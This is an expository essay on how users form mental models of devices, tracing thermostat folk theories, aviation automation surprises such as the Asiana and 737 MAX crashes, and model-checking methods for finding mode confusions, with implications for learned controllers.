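# When learned models replace deterministic device controllers: how users' expectations break and how predictability can be kept

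## How people learn to predict a device

A device controller turns an input, such as a button press, a spoken phrase or a sensor reading, into an action. For most of the history of household appliances and cars, engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand or built them into the wiring. People learned those rules, or something close enough to them, by using the device. Manufacturers now put models trained on data into many of the same products. Voice assistants run on language models, and some cars steer by neural networks. The response to a familiar command can then depend on how the user worded it, what came before it and which software version is running. Whether people can still predict such devices depends a good deal on how they predicted the old ones.

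People predict what a device will do next using a mental model, which is their working idea of how the device behaves. This model usually differs from the device's circuit diagram, but it doesn't have to match the diagram to be useful.

### One light, three controllers

When a hallway light has one wall switch, up is on and down is off, and most people learn this in a single try. The switch is a deterministic controller, meaning it gives the same output whenever its input and its internal state are the same. If an electrician adds a second switch at the far end of the hall, pushing the first one up will turn the light on or off depending on the position of the second. The circuit is still deterministic, but it now has two modes. A mode is a setting or internal state that determines how a device responds to a given input. Householders replace the rule "up is on" with a weaker one, "flick it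 and it changes", which holds in both modes.

Suppose the household then connects the light to an older voice assistant that recognises only set phrases. "Hall light on" works whenever the microphone catches it, but the assistant doesn't recognise "could we have some light out here". The user learns the phrase much as they learned the switch. The assistant may also have modes, so that with a night setting active, the same phrase might bring the lamp up to only a fifth of its brightness. The controller is still deterministic, but the user can see less of its state.

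In the third version, a language model turns the user's words into an instruction for the lamp. This is a learned controller, control software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by engineers. The vague request for "some light out here" now works. But the same request might light the hall on Monday and both the hall and the stairs on Tuesday, and two phrasings that mean the same thing to the speaker may produce different results.

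A controller can learn its behaviour from data and still be deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. A trained network does this if its internal numbers no longer change and it runs exactly the same arithmetic each time. Even then, the user might not notice the consistency, because "hall light on" and "turn the hall light on" are the same request to the person speaking, but the software receives them as different inputs and may respond differently to each.

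### The thermostat and the gas pedal

Home heating provides the classic evidence of how far a mental model can differ from the machine and still be useful. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Willett Kempton (1986) chose to study the thermostat partly because nobody learns about it at school. People typically adjust it more than once a day, so they must be using some theory of it, which they must have learned from experience or from each other.

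Kempton drew on exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households, then on eight longer interviews with 12 people about comfort and thermostats. Asking people directly how a thermostat works helped little, since they tended to say they didn't know. Kempton learned more by posing a situation (you come in, the house is cold, what do you do?), asking which other devices were similar, and inferring people's theories from their answers and metaphors.

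People described two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting. The furnace has one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not harder. A Michigan farmer said that once the house gets up to temperature, "she'll kick off automatically". In the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat flows, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, explained this theory most clearly, comparing the dial to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of warm air fast, then turn it down. Asked for similar devices, he named electric mixers and taps, but said light switches were "more binary". Heating engineers agree with the feedback theory. The thermostat contains a temperature-activated switch that can turn the furnace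 on or off but cannot vary its output.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is widely cited, but the evidence for it is thin. There was no national survey, and of the 12 people in the longer interviews, two gave the full theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of residents of 38 new houses, 62% said a cold house would reach the desired temperature sooner with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had just asked them. Kempton's estimate is best read as "a lot of people", and he suspected that most people hold some mixture of the valve and feedback theories.

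Automatic recordings of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses provide a little more evidence. In one house, the setting changed around 8 a.m., at noon and in the early evening, as it would if the residents held the feedback theory. In another, somebody changed it nearly every waking hour, to anywhere from 61 to 85 °F. That looks like someone using the thermostat as a valve, but nobody interviewed these families, and Kempton conceded that a household disagreement over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

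Although the valve theory is wrong, many of its predictions hold in practice. Valve theorists expect to turn the heat up in colder weather. A true thermostat should make this unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder, so turning it up is right. Valve theorists also set the dial high to warm up quickly. The furnace runs no faster, but people who have just come in from the cold still feel chilled when the air reaches the normal temperature, because their clothes and the walls are cold, so overshooting for a while does make them comfortable sooner. Valve theorists are also right that a lower setting burns less fuel, though the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One woman's husband held the more accurate feedback theory but wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm all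 the furniture again in the morning. However, valve theorists adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste energy when they forget to turn it back.

The valve theory could do all this because the thermostat kept responding in the same way. Bill had learned what result each turn of the dial produced, and he could predict from that even though his explanation was false. If the same turn had produced different results from one week to the next, he could not have used the gas pedal analogy to work out why. This is an inference, since Kempton tested no inconsistent thermostat, but it is hard to see what else could have kept a false theory in use for so long.

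The valve theory was durable. During the interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten this explanation and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a husband or wife out of the valve theory.

In later British work, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* again found distinct and inaccurate models of home heating. But in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a year of records from smart radiator valves in 47 flats showed that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so it made little difference which theory they held. Researchers who study AI systems still distinguish between understanding how a system behaves and understanding how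 it works inside, which *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies by Sanchez and colleagues (2026), describes as the classic division. Bill understood how his thermostat behaved but not how it worked inside. The review also found studies that treat people's models of AI as analogies, or as pictures of something human-like. People thought about heating in both ways, as when Bill compared his thermostat to a pedal and the farmer called the furnace "she".

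### Models built through use

People misunderstand many devices besides thermostats. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 book chapter by Donald Norman, reports his observations of people using calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. He concluded that their understanding was "surprisingly meager". Their mental models were incomplete, and they forgot the details of systems they had not used for a while. The models also had no firm boundaries, so people applied the rules of one device to another. People had trouble running the models in their heads. They kept up superstitions that took little effort, and preferred pressing extra buttons to thinking harder.

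In Norman's calculator study, experienced users pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One said "you never know", because sometimes a press doesn't register. On the four-function calculator, clearing everything did take two presses. The extra presses could be sensible, since they spared people from remembering which machine needed what and gave them one rule that was safe everywhere. In the middle of a calculation, the same uncertainty made people avoid CLEAR for fear of wiping too much. Norman's evidence is informal, because he watched people think aloud and gave no counts, but he makes only the modest claim that people keep adjusting a mental model through use until it gives a workable result, which doesn't have to be accurate.

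In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) point out that an operator's model of a complex device must be incomplete because the device has too many possible behaviours to know, and that repeated use can add false beliefs to the model as well as true ones.

### What the user counts on

Users' mental models of a device are incomplete, easily forgotten and possibly wrong, so the device needs to support them, most obviously by giving the same result for the same input. In a textbook treatment, *Usability paradigms and principles*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993) define predictability as "determining effect of future actions based on past interaction history". Users can't rely on that history if repeating an action does not repeat its effect. In *Non-determinism as a paradigm for understanding the user interface*, Alan Dix (1990) argues that people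 need some "deterministic ground". For example, a touch typist can watch the screen, where the unexpected happens, because the keys stay in the same place.

The user also needs the device to show what it did. Norman's later book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), describes a refrigerator that did this poorly. It had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the freezer and fresh food compartments, so moving either affected both. But the controls were labelled as if each set the temperature of its own compartment. The manual advised waiting 24 hours after any change. Norman believed he had worked out the true arrangement, but he still could not set the temperature because he could not discover which control did which job. Bill's false theory survived because turning the dial brought warm air from the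 vent. With the refrigerator, the result of each change took a day to appear, so even a correct theory was not much use.

An indicator can show too little as well as show it too late. In an example from Moses and Shamo, a driver whose brake-fluid warning light is off knows only that the fluid is above the critical level, not whether it is leaking. If the light is unreliable, the driver does not know whether the fluid is above that level either.

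Finally, users expect a device not to change without notice. According to *The Design of Everyday Things*, a simplified model is useful only while its assumptions hold. The book gives the example of a document that appears to be on the user's own computer but is stored on a distant server. If the connection drops, the text stays on the screen but the user can no longer save it. The user has done nothing new and can't explain the failure using the old model. A software update can have the same effect on a voice command, and the change may last longer than a lost connection usually does.

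### Accuracy, consistency, predictability and determinism

People who call a device reliable may mean any of four things. Accuracy is how often it does the right thing. Consistency is whether repeating a request produces the same outcome. Predictability is whether the user can say beforehand what will happen. Determinism means that the software always produces the same output from the same input and internal state.

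Two devices can be equally accurate but differ in consistency, which affects what users can learn about them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores a task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. For example, two assistants for the hall light might each be tested repeatedly on ten different commands. One carries out nine of them every time and always fails on the tenth, while the other carries out each of the ten on nine tries out of ten. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. Users of the first will soon stop using the tenth command, but users of the second have no such pattern to learn because every command fails equally often.

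When Rabanser and colleagues applied such measures to 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that outcomes were only modestly consistent, even among the newest models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. The tasks were web research and simulated customer service, which involve many more steps than switching on a lamp, so the scores do not apply to home devices. Still, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which is a reason not to infer one from the other.

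Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean that a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field. Users could still be unable to predict a perfectly calibrated assistant if they never see its confidence figure.

Better accuracy can make a system harder to predict. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may correctly use the first only for arithmetic, conclude that the second can do all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the more capable model. To see how people extrapolate, the researchers asked survey respondents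 how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They gathered 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse on the questions people would have trusted them with, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. The models tested are now old, but people probably still generalize from one success to the next, so someone who hears an assistant handle "dim everything except the kitchen" will assume that "hall light on" will work too.

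A deterministic system can still be unpredictable to its users. Dix describes two computer systems that each choose between two prompts for the day. One checks whether the number of days since 1900 is prime, and the other uses the decay of a slightly radioactive substance. A programmer would call the first deterministic and the second random, but a user cannot tell them apart. Conversely, a music system with random pitch errors of one part per million is deterministic to any listener.

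Dix also gives a formal condition. Write I(*p*) for the effect a user sees after a sequence of commands *p*. The system is predictable if, for any sequences *p*, *q* and *r*,

I(*p*) = I(*q*) implies I(*pr*) = I(*qr*).

If two histories lead to the same visible situation, the user's next action will have the same result in both. The voice-controlled hall light with a night setting violates this condition. The lamp is off in either mode, but when the user says "hall light on", it comes on fully in one and dimly in the other. A small indicator showing the night setting would fix this without any change to the controller. Dix notes that the condition is usually too strict if the "effect" means only what is on display, and trivial if it means the system's complete internal state. Hidden modes like this have surprised trained pilots using autopilots that were working as designed. For Dix, the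 worst case is a user who doesn't know that their knowledge is incomplete, confidently expects one thing and gets another.

A system that makes mistakes can still be quite predictable if the mistakes follow a pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers judge whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 for accepting bad advice. They could also decline the advice and have the answer computed for no gain, so to earn money they had to learn when the AI was wrong. When the errors followed a clean rule, such as "wrong on small circles and right on everything else", the share of workers choosing correctly climbed towards 100% over the rounds. When the AI erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to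 half. Rules with two parts were harder to learn than rules with one.

Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which may make people seem to have learned better than they did. More importantly, the researchers wrote Marvin's errors themselves, so the experiment shows that people can learn to predict a fallible system whose failures are simple and regular, but not how often training produces a controller that fails this way.

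## Surprises from fixed automation in the cockpit

The workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had to learn only one rule, but the automation in a 1980s airliner used many. Engineers had written them all and the software followed them exactly, yet experienced pilots often could not predict what the aircraft would do next. Earl Wiener, who studied crews as airlines introduced these aircraft, reported that the most common questions in the new cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

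Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, spent much of the 1990s finding out what prompted those questions. In 1997, they and Charles Billings published a handbook chapter titled "Automation Surprises." An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected.

### What surprised the pilots

Their early work was on the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a route from takeoff to landing. Pilots can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard unit, or they can dial a single target, such as a new altitude, on a separate panel and press a button to select the mode for reaching it. Short codes on a display in front of each pilot show which modes are active.

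For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. With so few replies, these percentages may overstate the problem, since pilots who had experienced it had more reason to answer. The pilots' accounts of their experiences are more useful than the percentages.

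In 38 reports, pilots were puzzled by how the computer calculated a climb or descent. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on an air traffic controller's instruction, but the computer still had their original plan to cruise at 31,000. When the aircraft reached the descent point shown on the display, it kept flying level. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

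Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. For example, a pilot might select a fixed rate of climb that was too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed. The system would then switch to a different mode, and the rate of climb would change sharply.

The airline also ran three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for some entries. An entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. Data entry accounted for 54 reports, and some of these problems contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitude.

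Sarter also watched ten crews training to move to the 737-300. They learned the routine procedures quickly. In the later sessions, which introduced failures and more complicated situations, they had the same difficulties working pilots had reported.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then based a test on these reports. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were just finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

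The pilots handled unusual events much worse. Just before takeoff, the instructor asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft the autothrottle, which sets engine power, drives the throttle levers forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots and then stops moving them. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

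Pilots also had to say how they would get out of the automatic approach mode if an air traffic controller suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Seven did not know how. Later the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The display showed the failure only by removing some symbols, and a few pilots who were looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice.

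Five of the six newer pilots forgot at least once to switch on the mode needed to reach a new target they had entered. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would need to be told only the target.

The test was limited because the pilots were volunteers and described the aborted takeoff instead of carrying it out. Two of them said they would have held the levers back by hand just in case, although Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think to do this. Still, the gap between routine and unusual tasks is large, and some pilots were unaware of it. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

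To find out whether later automated designs were easier to follow than the early 737-300, Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, put pilots of the more advanced Airbus A320 through a full simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The A320's automation did more on its own, so there were more situations in which pilots could step in late, or not at all, when it did something they didn't want.

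### How a surprise builds up

Pilots are surprised partly because the automation has so many modes. The 737's system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and a pilot had to know how each one flew the aircraft and how to switch between them. Modes also change without a command from the pilot, when the aircraft reaches a target or a protective limit takes effect.

Even a deliberate input may start a mode that the pilot did not intend. Sarter and Woods give the example of an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Selecting a lower altitude did not usually change the mode. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the same selection started a mode called "open descent", which set the engines to idle and held the chosen speed by descending as steeply as necessary. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was within that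 range. The crew discovered the mode change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The system did not meet Dix's condition for predictability, because the two situations looked alike to the pilot.

The display did show the active mode, but only as a short code among many other things to watch. One pilot quoted in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) said that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter found that crews usually noticed a mismatch through the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have had little time to correct it.

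Weak feedback also stops pilots from correcting their mental models, because they cannot learn from a mode change they never notice. Pilots tend to stick to a few methods they know well, so they can hold a false belief for years before it matters on a flight. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate command, the user's mental model does not cover that action, and the feedback is weak.

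### Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco

In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A320 pilots set their descent in a small window that could show either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute, depending on the mode. The crew probably expected a slope of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots would lose a little under 900 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, which appeared in the window as "33". The French commission of inquiry could not prove how this happened, but it considered confusion between the two modes one of the likely explanations. Sarter and Woods note that a pilot would say the two instructions aloud in quite different words, but that they looked almost the same on this kind of display.

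At Nagoya in April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The crew wanted to continue the landing, so the first officer pushed the control column forward with the autopilot engaged, expecting the nose to go down. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which countered the push by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface on the tail, to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's accident investigators found that Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let the pilot's push disconnect the autopilot, but that the airline had not yet installed it.

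The crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 is the best documented of the three as a case of mode confusion. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster. But the altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change.

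The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. Instead the speed kept falling. The crew noticed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. The tail struck a seawall and three passengers died. Moore, writing for the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that the pilot was "astonished" that the system had let the speed drop so far.

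Small differences in the state of the system would have changed the outcome. When the crew hand-flew an approach, the airline's informal practice was to turn off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turn one back on. The crew did roughly this, but never had both switches off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The 777 also had a function that added power when the speed fell too low. It worked when the autothrottle was off, but not when it was in HOLD. An NTSB investigator quoted in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* said it would probably have increased power 20 seconds before impact if it had been available.

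The airline argued that the crew had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to watch the airspeed and reacting late. But it also found that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, and its list of contributing factors included the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The false belief does not explain the crash on its own, because a crew that held it would still have avoided the crash by watching the airspeed.

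### A new function behind familiar controls

The pilots at Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco at least knew about the automation they were using. In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 took off in a Boeing 737 MAX with a control function they had never heard of, and crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

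Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the 737 MAX would handle like the previous 737. In some conditions, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the absence of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

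Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain how MCAS changed the effect of a familiar action. Several automatic systems can command the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. If one of them fails and pushes the nose down, the pilot's natural response is to pull back on the control column. A switch at the base of the column then cuts off the motor. But MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor when the autopilot was driving it, but not when MCAS was. A pilot who could not tell which system was responsible could not predict what pulling back would do, even though the designer could predict it completely. Barshi and colleagues call this "apparent non-determinism".

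On the Lion Air flight, the confusion began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side was misreading the wing's angle to the air. At liftoff, the captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the altitude and airspeed readings on the two sides disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, a normal step after takeoff, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which relied on the same sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it each time with a thumb switch that adjusts the stabiliser, apparently without telling the first officer. After 21 activations, the captain handed over control. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived.

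Of the cockpit cases, the 737 MAX is the closest to a manufacturer putting a learned model behind an existing voice assistant or driving aid. The controls look the same, and the maker may intend the product to feel the same, so the user has no reason to suspect that an old habit now has a different effect. Telling users about the change is necessary, but the second crash suggests that it is not enough, because the Ethiopian crew supposedly did know about MCAS and had received a reminder of how to disable it. One difference is that both MAX crashes also involved a failed sensor, whereas a software change can surprise people even when every part works.

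### How often it happens, and two explanations

Accidents are a poor guide to how common automation surprises are. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot could expect one serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The survey could count only surprises that pilots had noticed and remembered.

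De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey propose that people come to trust automation too much, stop checking it and lose track of the situation. Amy Rankin and colleagues propose that people continually fit what they see to their current understanding and are surprised when the fit fails. De Boer and Dekker call the first model normative, because it compares the pilot with an ideal standard of attention, and the second a sensemaking model.

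De Boer and Dekker argued that if the trust model were correct, a surprise should sharply reduce pilots' trust, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal it, and pilots should blame it on too much trust or poor awareness. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a marked drop. Pilots had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves. When asked about causes, 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. They concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three tests.

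The first two results favour it, though people may like to remember that they spotted a problem themselves. The third is weaker than it looks. The paper gives too much trust as a cause in 12% of cases, but that is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked. Those 38 mentions are 21% of the 180 surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, as the 63% for malfunctions must be, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker also interpret most of the "malfunctions" as misunderstandings, arguing that certified aircraft systems rarely fail. They are probably right, but the largest group of answers supports their model only after this reinterpretation.

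### Whether "mode confusion" explains anything

De Boer and Dekker argue that terms such as "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness" explain nothing and lead people to blame the operator. "Mode confusion" can be criticized in the same way. Saying that the Asiana pilot was confused about the mode may only repeat that the pilot thought the autothrottle was controlling speed when it wasn't.

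One can reply to the critics with Woods and Sarter's definition, under which a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. The second condition is a fact about the design, so anyone with the specification can look for it before an accident. They can list the inputs whose effects depend on the mode and check whether the display distinguishes those modes. Software can partly automate this search through a technique called model checking. Nobody can search a design for complacency this way. But the critics are right if investigators apply the label without going on to find the input, the modes and the missing cue.

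In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprising events and analysed 178 questionnaires. In the easiest case, an aircraft overshot its turn onto the runway's guidance beam, as it might have done under a human pilot, and 83% gave only sound explanations. The figure was 49% for an aircraft that kept climbing after the pilot had selected a lower altitude, because it was already in a mode for capturing the previous one. It fell to 21% when the cause lay in descent calculations that the pilot could not see. Neither flying experience nor time on automated aircraft predicted who would explain the events well. The difficulty depended heavily on how much of the logic the design hid, although pilots facing the same event also differed in ways the researchers could not account for.

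### What carries over to learned controllers

None of these surprises came from randomness. Given the same settings, sensor readings and history, the software would have done the same thing again. Making a learned controller deterministic would therefore not stop it from surprising people. Something said several minutes earlier can still change its response, like an unnamed mode. A cockpit display can show the word HOLD, but it is less clear what a voice assistant should show when an earlier remark has changed how it will interpret the next one.

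Success with everyday commands is also weak evidence that a user understands the device. The simulator pilots were fluent in routine flight and had no way of noticing what they didn't know. The same could easily be true of someone who has used an assistant for years to set timers and switch on lamps. Pilots were still surprised about three times a year despite training and regular checks. Household users get neither, although a surprise is usually just a nuisance for them.

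The aviation remedies are harder to transfer to learned controllers. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB recommended that Boeing develop better training on the 777's autothrottle modes. Boeing could do this because it had a rule to teach: the autothrottle does not control speed in HOLD mode. Engineers of a learned controller may have no such rule to write down, even when they can reproduce the surprising behavior exactly.

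## Checking a user's model against the machine

Engineers can use model checking to search a device's written rules for surprises. They describe the machine as a set of states and the inputs that move it between them, and describe the user's mental model in the same way. A program then feeds both descriptions the same inputs, in every possible order, and reports any point where they disagree. A disagreement the user can't see is a potential automation surprise.

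The hall light with a night setting is small enough to check by hand. The machine has a lamp that can be off, dim or bright, and a night setting that a clock turns on at ten. The user's model has only a lamp that is off or bright. At nine, "hall light on" gives a bright lamp in both. If the user turns the lamp off and repeats the command after ten, the machine gives a dim lamp, but the user's model still predicts a bright one. The machine and the model diverged at ten, but the user finds out only at the next command. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives an abstract example of the same delay, in which a machine and a user's model diverge at the second input but their outputs match until the fourth.

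### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

The standard worked example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 on the altitude dial. This armed "capture", a setting that makes the autopilot stop the climb at the dialled altitude. The captain chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute and, at 4,000 feet, switched to a mode that varies the climb rate to hold a chosen airspeed.

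Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to its target altitude for the autopilot to switch itself to a separate levelling-off mode and disarm capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the climb rate up to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its target. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed, and the only sign that it had since disarmed was a small display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

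In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), John Rushby reduced this to three variables: the autopilot's mode (fixed climb rate, fixed airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude), whether capture is armed, and whether the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the dialled altitude. Rushby left out heights and speeds because the mode changes depend only on whether the aircraft is near its target or has reached it. In the pilot's model, pressing the capture button turns the belief on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off, but getting near the altitude doesn't change it.

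The two descriptions agree as long as the following condition holds:

pilot expects to stop = (capture is armed **or** autopilot is levelling off)

A program called Murφ took about a quarter of a second on a desktop computer of the time to try the possible sequences of events and find one that broke the condition.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
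| Start | Fixed climb rate | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Fixed climb rate | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears its altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Fixed climb rate | No | Yes |

This is what happened to the crew in the simulator. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the search again, which showed that a pilot who armed capture and then pressed the button to hold the current altitude would now unexpectedly disarm capture. Rushby undid that part of the change, and the next search found another surprise. If a pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling off, meaning to cancel, capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway.

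Rushby finally made the button do nothing during levelling off. The search then covered all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. However, this repair changed the pilot's model as well as the machine, so it works only for pilots who know that the button has no effect at that point.

Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and mismatches appeared everywhere. Rushby then gave the machine a light showing whether capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. The pilot's belief could still be wrong between actions, but it was always right immediately after one, which is when the pilot needs to know what the action has done.

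Rushby did not know whether these rules matched the real autopilot, and he made up the pilot's model from what a pilot might plausibly believe. This matters less because he was trying to find faults, not to prove that there were none. If a sensible belief leads to a surprise, designers have something to fix, whoever holds the belief. His method covers all the possible sequences, while a simulator trial covers only a few, but it relies on a crude model of a pilot instead of a real one. It cannot show, for example, that a pilot was too busy to look at the light. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined this kind of search with simulation.

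The same search can check a mental model that a user learned on one machine against a different machine. Rushby suggested doing this for pilots moving from the Airbus A320 to the A340. A manufacturer could do it for an old thermostat and its replacement, provided both run on rules someone can write down.

### Whether the display is sufficient

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also ran a machine and a user's model together, but they did it to check whether the display gives users enough information to follow what the machine is doing. Their method, which Bredereke and Lankenau review, searches the combined states for three kinds of problem. In an "error" state, the user's model is in a different mode from the machine. In a "blocking" state, the user can trigger a change that is missing from their model. In an "augmenting" state, the user's model includes a change that the machine won't make.

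The display needs to distinguish two of the machine's states only if the same action, taken in each, would lead to results that the user must tell apart. By this standard, the unlit hall lamp, which fails Dix's stricter condition, is good enough for a household that just wants some light, but not for someone who needs a bright lamp to see the stairs.

Degani and Heymann also proposed an algorithm that generates the interface and the information for the manual from a description of the machine. Their approach requires the machine to be deterministic.

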